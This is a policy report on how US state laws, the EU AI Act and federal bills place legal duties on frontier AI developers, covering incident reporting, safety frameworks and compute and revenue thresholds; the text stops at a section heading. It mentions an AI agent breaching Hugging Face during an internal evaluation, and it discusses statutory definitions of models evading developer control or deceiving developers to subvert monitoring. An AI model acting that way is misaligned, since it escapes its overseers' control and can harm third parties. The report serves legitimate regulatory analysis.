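# Writing legal duties that change how frontier AI developers work

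## What a legal duty on an AI lab consists of, and which laws contain one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. US laws set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies are commonly called labs, or "frontier developers" in the statutes. The first American statute to deal specifically with the gravest risks of their models was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

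Several labs had already published their own plans for handling severe risks before California passed SB 53. The legislature acknowledged this in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but said that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". Much of what legislators have done since the labs published those voluntary plans is turn them into legal obligations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on rules that make labs publish and implement a safety framework.

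The state laws of California, New York and Illinois use mostly the same terms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a lab's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier AI framework is a lab's documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

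### Where a duty can attach in a model's life

The law can apply to a lab during training, before a finished model exists. In training, the lab runs a very large body of data through the model and adjusts its weights, which are billions of numerical parameters. Later rounds of training shape how the model behaves. SB 53 counts anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model as a frontier developer. Legislators care about theft of the weights because anyone who copies them has the model, and under SB 53 a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. A proposal in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would go much further in regulating this stage. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, make companies keep within bounds on "the rate of growth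 in capabilities".

Evaluation comes next, partly overlapping with the previous step. The lab tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. Each of the three state statutes requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own danger thresholds, and then to keep the commitments in that description. None of them names a test that a lab must run.

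Labs also use models internally, sometimes well before releasing them to the public. A law that covers only release misses this use. SB 53 covers it, though lightly. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight, and a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

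Release is the easiest point for an outsider to see. Under the state laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside tester does not count if evaluation is the main purpose. The lab must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Labs keep changing models after release, and they must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version". Under SB 53, a large developer defines in its own framework how much change is substantial.

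Other duties apply at set intervals or after an event, whatever stage the model has reached. A large developer must review its framework every year, and a lab must report any accident.

The stage at which a rule applies can determine whether it covers the events that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means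 deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so under that wording the bill would probably not have applied.

### The parts of a duty

A working legal duty specifies eight things: who owes it, what triggers it, what that person must do or avoid, to what standard, by when, what record the act leaves, who receives the record, and what happens to someone who fails. Drafters rarely put all eight in one sentence, so a reader who looks only at the sentence containing "shall" will often misjudge what the law requires.

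SB 53's clause on reporting accidents is a good example because it is short and looks complete. It is in section 22757.13(c)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code.

| Part | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | "a frontier developer", whatever its revenue |
| Trigger | "discovering the critical safety incident" |
| Act | "shall report any critical safety incident" that concerns one of its frontier models |
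| Standard of performance | None in the clause: the lab either reports in time or breaks the law |
| Deadline | "within 15 days"; a neighbouring clause cuts this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Record | A report with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of it, and whether internal use was involved |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
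| Sanction | In section 22757.15: a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek, and only from a large frontier developer |

Every frontier developer must make the report in the top row, but the penalty in the bottom row applies only to large ones. A lab with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and hides an accident has broken the law, but the chapter provides no fine for it. (Other California law might still apply, since the act leaves existing remedies alone.) The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same limit.

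The trigger depends on a narrow definition elsewhere in the statute. Theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same limit applies to loss of control of a model. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not oblige the lab to report anything to California. The act's separate chapter on whistleblowers defines the term more broadly, so there a theft also counts if it damages property. No injury is needed when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

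SB 53 does not define "discovering", and a lab could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation was over. New York's law closes off most of that argument by starting its 72-hour clock when the lab either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test, also with a 72-hour deadline. The cut from SB 53's 15 days to 72 hours is more visible, but the change of trigger may matter as much, because a short deadline does little if the lab controls when it starts.

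The reporting duty doesn't need a standard of performance, because reporting is a simple act and a court can tell whether it happened. Compliance is harder to judge under SB 53's central duty, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This is a management-based duty, meaning that the lab must make and follow its own plan, and the plan supplies most of the standard. The lab must describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics. New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which makes the duty slightly easier to enforce. Neither state's framework clause sets a maximum level of risk.

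### The instruments and their status in December 2026

A law can be enacted, enter into force and begin to impose a particular duty in different years, and summaries of these laws easily confuse these dates. Of the three state statutes, only California's is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment she had negotiated with legislators on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2025 wording will never apply.

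Illinois has the most staggered timetable. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to a note by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the yearly audit become compulsory only on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no later date, so it applies from the start of 2027. Through that year, a large developer must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, although in practice California's law already makes the same companies keep one.

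Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice is formally voluntary. Providers may show that they meet the Act's duties by following the Code or in some other way.

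The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, has had two versions. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill, whose sponsors included Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would set one national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. That version would also stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would instead keep more protective state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. On the same day the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the plan that became the SAFE AI Act draft, and by 4 December Senator Adam Schiff had put forward the MONITOR Act. Anthropic has also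 proposed a draft bill to legislators, AEGIS, which has no legal force.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only voluntary instrument in the table. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

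| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it demands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | | | |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework; all frontier developers publish a report at release and report critical safety incidents | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | New York State Senate |
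| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, with a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Applicable since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure; the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply | AI Act, Article 55 |
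| **Proposed** | | | |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Model information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review, in place of state rules on the same matters | Ripon Advance |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary of 19 November 2026; no bill text as of 26 November | A federal floor under state law, with power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards | Broadband Breakfast; Hashim and colleagues |
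| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the labs test models before internal or external deployment; models must meet government standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, new in early December 2026 | A licence before a model's release, with checks by independent verification organisations | Hashim and colleagues |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The Western Journal |

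California has since added to SB 53 with two laws that Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for private organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November he also published recommendations, which are not law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would give the state power to set baseline standards, order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

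The federal rows deserve the most caution. In September the July bill was still waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped would take place in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their texts in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but may well change them first. Even if the SAFE draft passed quickly, most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once.

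The Accord has a shorter timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Of the eight parts of a legal duty, this requirement has a person, an act and a deadline, but it lacks a statutory sanction. SB 53 may unintentionally supply part of one. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. A large lab that knowingly and falsely told the public it had put the Accord's controls in place could face a penalty in California for the statement, though not for the missing controls.

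## Choosing the kind of duty and where its detail is written

Before choosing any wording, a drafter has to identify the practice that should change and ask whether labs would adopt it without a law. Labs already have reason to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since a disaster traced to their product could ruin them. A duty to test may therefore only need to make an existing practice visible and hard to drop. Labs have less reason to hold back a finished model while a competitor sells a similar one, so a duty to hold back has to outweigh the lost sales.

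Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, address this question with a small model of a firm's choices. The firm first decides whether to study a risk and plan for it, which costs Cp. Before planning, it knows only the expected value, E(M), of its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. It learns the actual value, M, after planning. The law can add an expected penalty for not planning, P1, and another for planning and then doing nothing, P2. Without either penalty, there are four cases.

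| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must compel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. In the third, a duty only to carry out plans can backfire, as their worked example shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. E(M) is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will enforce whatever the planning uncovers, and there is also a 10% chance of uncovering a change that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. A duty to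 carry out plans therefore needs to come with at least some duty to plan in a way the regulator can observe.

Frontier labs probably belong in the third row for biological risk. Several of them published safety plans before any statute required one, so planning seems to be in their interest, while delaying a lucrative release may not be. SB 53 binds a large lab to the plan it publishes and also lists what the plan must cover, so the lab cannot avoid obligations by planning nothing. It can still choose commitments that cost it little. Reputation aside, a lab has a financial reason to keep an expensive commitment only if keeping it would lose the lab less than P2. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for a company at the act's $500 million threshold.

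### Five forms of duty

A law can apply when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. A management-based duty applies at the planning stage. A prescriptive rule specifies a step the firm must take or a technology it must use. A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. The other two kinds are disclosure duties, which require the firm to give information to the public or the government, and prior-approval duties, which forbid an act until an official permits it.

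The clauses below are illustrations and are not taken from any existing law. They all aim to stop developers from releasing a model that can give real help with a biological weapon unless it has working safeguards.

| Form | Draft clause | What a lab may still do | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall publish its tests for help with biological weapons, their results, and its safeguards." | Release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, if it reports them truthfully | Whether the report is complete and true |
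| Management-based duty | "A developer shall write, publish and follow a plan stating what level of biological capability calls for safeguards and how it will check that they work." | Set the danger level high, choose an easy check, and release any model its own plan allows | Whether the lab followed its plan, and whether the plan is good enough if the law requires that too |
| Prescriptive rule | "A developer shall run Test T on each frontier model and, if the score exceeds S, shall screen all requests and answers with a filter of Type F." | Release once it has taken these steps, even if users easily get round the filter | In advance, that T detects the danger and F stops it; afterwards, only whether the lab took the steps |
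| Performance standard | "A developer shall not release a frontier model that, with its safeguards running, raises a novice's chance of making a listed pathogen by more than X%." | Use any safeguards, or none, as long as the model stays under the limit | How to measure that chance before release, and what X should be |
| Prior approval | "A developer shall not release a frontier model until the Agency finds that its safeguards against biological misuse work." | Nothing until the agency decides; then release the model in the approved form | Enough about each model to decide in time, and a test of what "work" means |

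The difficult word in the aim is "working", and who defines it depends on the form of duty. The lab defines it under disclosure and the management-based duty, while the drafter defines it under the prescriptive rule, perhaps years before the model exists. The rule in the table already has a gap, because it assumes that the lab runs the model on its own computers. If the lab publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filter. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

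The performance standard comes closest to the aim, but the regulator cannot apply it by waiting to see whether an attack happens, so it needs a substitute measure, such as a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Developers could then prepare models to do well on that measure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a stark case of a company gaming its rules.

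Disclosure usually depends on somebody reacting to what the lab publishes. Customers can punish a lab whose product harms them, but most of the people a pathogen would kill are not the lab's customers and could not protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Coglianese and Lazer say disclosure can also work because collecting the information may make managers notice and care about a risk. On that view, disclosure is a basic kind of management-based duty.

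Real laws mix the forms. The state statutes combine disclosure with a management-based duty, and the MONITOR Act would require prior approval. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds something close to a performance standard for the largest labs. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test is very open because it gives assessors no scale for weighing benefits against risk. A lab whose model speeds up vaccine research could argue that the benefit justifies a considerable risk of misuse.

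### Rules, standards and plans

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator sets afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. How much detail a law contains is a separate question (Kaplow, 2012, *General Characteristics of Rules*). SB 53's framework clause, for example, is long but sets no maximum level of risk.

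A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right behaviour in advance. It is easier to apply, because it spares each firm from predicting what a standard will mean and each tribunal from deciding. Drafting a speed limit is worthwhile because it applies to millions of journeys. A rule on biological safeguards would apply to a handful of labs releasing a limited number of models, so it would save much less work, which favours a standard. But if a court decides what "reasonable safeguards" meant only after an epidemic, its decision comes too late to prevent the harm. Prior approval avoids this problem, because an official applies the standard to a particular model before anyone can use it.

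Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of duty depends on what the government can observe. A performance standard suits a risk whose results officials can measure easily, while a prescriptive rule suits an industry where firms work in similar ways and the technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for a management-based duty, because firms know far more than the regulator about where the dangers are. Frontier AI fits this last case fairly well, since tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature and methods change from one generation of models to the next.

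However, one of the usual reasons for management-based duties, that there are too many facilities for any agency to study individually, applies poorly to frontier AI. The US workplace-safety rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, and the parallel environmental rule covered more than 15,000. Differences in the number of fish processors also help explain why Canada approved their safety plans in advance while the poorly funded US Food and Drug Administration checked them later. A regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps ten plans to read, so it could review each one before approving it, provided it employed people able to judge them.

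Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and moving towards specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. Some duties can be specific from the start, such as a lab's duty to report certain categories of information. The state laws roughly follow this pattern, setting exact deadlines for incident reports and using open-ended language for frameworks.

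Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions, two of which are in tension. They assume that labs are best placed to invent safety practices, which is a reason to leave labs free to do so, but also that labs' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason to distrust how labs use that freedom. Schuett and colleagues resolve this with close supervision, and suggest that some officials might even work permanently in the labs' offices. If a legislature adopts the broad principles without the supervision, labs will mostly be regulating themselves.

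Regulation does not always move from principles to rules, either. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and loosened them from the 1990s, after they had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues caution that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, which is certainly not true of AI regulators.

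### What happened in other industries

Most of the figures Coglianese and Lazer collected on management-based duties come from food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. Salmonella in the department's samples then fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. In national surveillance, the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections dropped by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

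Both are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The department also tested meat against performance standards for Salmonella and E. coli, so even if regulation caused the improvement, the plans may have caused only part of it.

The evidence on compliance is more worrying. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of them had not fully analysed their hazards. The sample was slightly less than 1% of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest. But incomplete analysis is a serious problem for any law that relies on plans, because a firm can follow its plan perfectly and still miss a hazard the plan left out.

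The department had inspectors at every plant. They could see whether workers followed the plan, but generally lacked the training to tell whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so its inspectors could only read the paperwork.

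Massachusetts tried a lighter version, a law that made firms using large quantities of toxic chemicals plan how to use less but did not make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that between 1990 and 1999 toxic chemical use fell by 41% and emissions fell by 87%. But other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average, so something else probably contributed.

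The main figure for the chemical-accident rules is a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the workplace rule dates from 1992 and the environmental rule from 1996, so half of that decade had passed before either existed.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that data of this kind cannot separate the effect of the duties from other causes. The Massachusetts survey still helps drafters of AI law see when a planning duty can work without enforcement. Using fewer chemicals often saves a firm money, so many of the plans paid for themselves. Safeguards against biological misuse directly save a lab much less, and they may irritate legitimate customers.

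### Where the detail can sit

After choosing a form, the drafter has to decide who writes the detail. The detail can go in the statute, an agency's regulations, a code of practice, a technical standard, or the lab's own plan. Schuett and colleagues suggest asking who has the expertise, how often the detail will need to change, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it. Legislatures are usually the slowest to make changes, but standards bodies can also be slow, especially if they need many participants to agree.

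California uses the two ends of this range and almost nothing in between. The statute lists the topics, and the lab's framework supplies the substance. The state's Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions each year and advises the legislature, which has to pass another law to change them. This keeps elected representatives in charge and gives labs a stable text. It also means that if every lab adopts a weak test for biological risk, no official can require a better one under the act. In November, Governor Newsom recommended that the state be able to set baseline standards, which would fill that gap.

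New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which can add detail without waiting for the legislature, within whatever limits the act sets. The department mainly regulates banks and insurers, so its AI rules will depend heavily on the people it hires.

The July FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the agency, under a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Existing large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment, which leaves them about six months to work from the final rules. The timetable is tight for the agency too, because the bill requires it to follow the usual federal procedure of publishing a proposal and considering comments.

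Commerce might well be late, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill handles that risk better for the duty to publish a framework than for the duty to have a licensed outside body assess it. The publication duty has its own date and list of topics, so it would bind labs even if Commerce never issued the regulations. The assessment duty starts only after Commerce has licensed a body with room for a client, so it would never start if Commerce licensed nobody. The November revision, which has no binding federal safety standards, may change all of this.

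The European Union puts the working detail in the Code of Practice, and a lab may depart from the Code if it meets the AI Act in another way. US food regulators have long used a similar method. Fish processors could depart from the Food and Drug Administration's guidance if they could show scientifically that their own measures were as safe. Regulators can revise such documents faster than a statute, and following them is a fairly safe way for firms to comply. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility it was meant to give them.

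EU law gives technical standards a stronger effect. If an appointed standards body writes a standard and a company follows it, the law presumes that the company complies with the legislation the standard supports. Companies then know how to comply, but a weak standard protects every company that follows it. Schuett and colleagues mention the risk that industry will dominate a standards body, and suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether a standard creates the presumption.

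Faster updating has drawbacks. A lab that plans a model two years ahead cannot know what rules will apply at release if an agency revises them every year. Delegation also moves political choices away from elected officials. A legislature gains little by settling technical questions in a statute, such as whether a particular laboratory test predicts real-world danger. But how much risk of mass death the public should accept in exchange for a useful model is a question of values. The July FRONTIER Act's only instruction on that question is that benefits should outweigh risks, and it leaves the weighing to outside assessors and the officials who license them.

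In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and may no longer accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, so the wording of the grant matters more than it used to. An instruction to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" is an express grant that should survive review. An agency that tried to derive the same requirements from a general duty to act safely would have a much weaker legal case. The decision governs how federal courts review federal agencies, and state courts apply their own rules to bodies such as New York's Department of Financial Services.

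Agencies could lose such cases even when courts were more deferential. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture's Salmonella standard exceeded the department's statutory powers, partly because it measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI performance standard could fail for a similar reason. If a statute regulates only what a developer does, and the agency's test measures a model after outsiders have altered it, the developer can argue that the agency is holding it responsible for other people's changes. A drafter who wants the test to cover such alterations should say so in the statute.

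### The case for private governance

Ball argues that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough and is also a poor choice for political reasons. Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several competing private bodies to set requirements and certify labs. Labs could choose whether to join, and those that met the heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (private lawsuits for damages) when users misuse their models.

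Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a related argument for the July FRONTIER Act, which would make participation mandatory for the largest labs. He says technical criteria written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas licensed private assessors could revise their methods without a new law. He also expects competition among assessors to attract skilled people, because labs will avoid an assessor that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

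But a lab wants speed and a low price from an assessor, and it has reason to avoid one that is more rigorous than its rivals, even though the public wants rigour. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem in other industries, where private certifiers probably have an incentive to please the clients who pay them. The regulator then has to work out whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the certifier should have noticed. King answers that Commerce can revoke the licence of an assessor that does biased or shoddy work. This works only if Commerce can recognise shoddy work, so the government still needs much of the expertise that private governance was meant to supply.

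Ball's version has a further difficulty in the biological-weapons example, because using a model to make a pathogen is misuse, and certification would protect the lab from lawsuits over misuse. Giving the lab that protection is worthwhile only if the certifier's requirements reduce the risk more than the threat of lawsuits would have. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, but joining is voluntary, so a lab that dislikes every certifier's requirements can stay out and accept the liability.

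## Deciding which companies, models and activities are covered

A duty binds only the companies that fit its definitions. The US laws and bills mostly select companies first by the computing power used to develop their models, then use revenue or spending to decide which of them owe heavier duties. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

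Legislatures base thresholds on facts a lab can know in advance, such as the size of the training run. Measuring danger directly would be ideal, but a lab can do that only by training and testing the model, and some duties have to start earlier. Legislatures therefore accept that their thresholds will sometimes cover the wrong companies.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models, a common estimate is

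C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

A model with 2×10^11 active parameters and 6×10^13 training tokens takes about 7.2×10^25 operations to train, which is below the US threshold of 10^26. If the lab then uses 4×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab rewards success, the total rises to 1.12×10^26. The model crosses the threshold only if the law counts this later training. SB 53 counts both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words.

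A lab could still dispute which operations count. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, many of which the lab throws away. If 3×10^25 of the 4×10^25 operations generated attempts and the other 1×10^25 adjusted the weights, a lab that counted just the adjustments would reach a total of 8.2×10^25 and stay outside the law. The statute's wording supports the larger count, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding "including computing used to generate training data".

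SB 53 is clearer about timing because it applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. A lab that plans the reinforcement learning from the outset is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training. Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act omit "intends to use", so a lab could argue under either that it has no frontier model until the running total passes 10^26.

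The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, so the model in the example crosses it before any reinforcement learning. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This lets officials correct mistakes in both directions, but it gives labs less certainty and officials more work.

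The main weakness of any compute threshold is that it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold. The December 2024 technical report on V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula, that is 3.3×10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the US threshold and a third of the European one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

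A lab could also train ten specialised models with 9×10^25 operations each and send every question to the most suitable one. It would have used 9×10^26 operations in total, but none of the models would qualify as a frontier model. The computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count either, even though some models do much better when they can work on a problem for longer.

### Revenue and spending

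The state laws' $500 million revenue test covers a company and its affiliates over the preceding calendar year. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but the previous year's figure can understate the size of a growing company. A lab with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028. More importantly, a model can be dangerous before it brings in any revenue.

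In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan started with the same figure as California. Their June draft defined large developers by $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their July FRONTIER Act replaced that with paired tests of revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, while a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Averaged over three years, the $50 million threshold is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's.

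A hypothetical lab has trained a model with 1.2×10^26 operations and spent $3 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It has no affiliates and offers its model across the United States and the EU. It earned $40 million last year. Under the July bill, its status depends on whether it was also selling anything in the two years before last year.

| Text | $40 million in its first year of sales | $40 million in each of three years |
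|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier developer, but not large | Same |
| June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Not large | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not large: $40 million is below the $50 million line | Large: $120 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Outside the bill | Same |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties apply, since revenue is irrelevant | Same |

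None of the state laws requires this lab to write a framework, although $3 billion could pay for a great deal of training. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

The July bill comes closer to measuring a lab's actual scale, but it still requires a lab to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A lab funded entirely by investors could spend $30 billion and still not count as large. In the top tier, a lab with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending would likewise escape assessment by an independent verification organisation. Dropping the revenue test would fix both cases. If the revenue test is meant to spare companies that cannot afford to comply, the spending test already does that.

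Spending is also hard to measure when a lab uses the same data centres to develop models and serve customers. The July bill counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, and does not mention the cost of serving customers. A lab might pay $16 billion for shared computing over 36 months. If it assigns half the cost to customers, its development spending on computing is $8 billion and it may stay below the top tier. If it assigns a quarter, the figure is $12 billion and it passes the spending test. The bill needs an accounting rule for shared costs so that labs cannot choose the split that suits them.

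As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. A new system has no prior-year revenue, so on that description the shutdown power wouldn't apply when the system first came out.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

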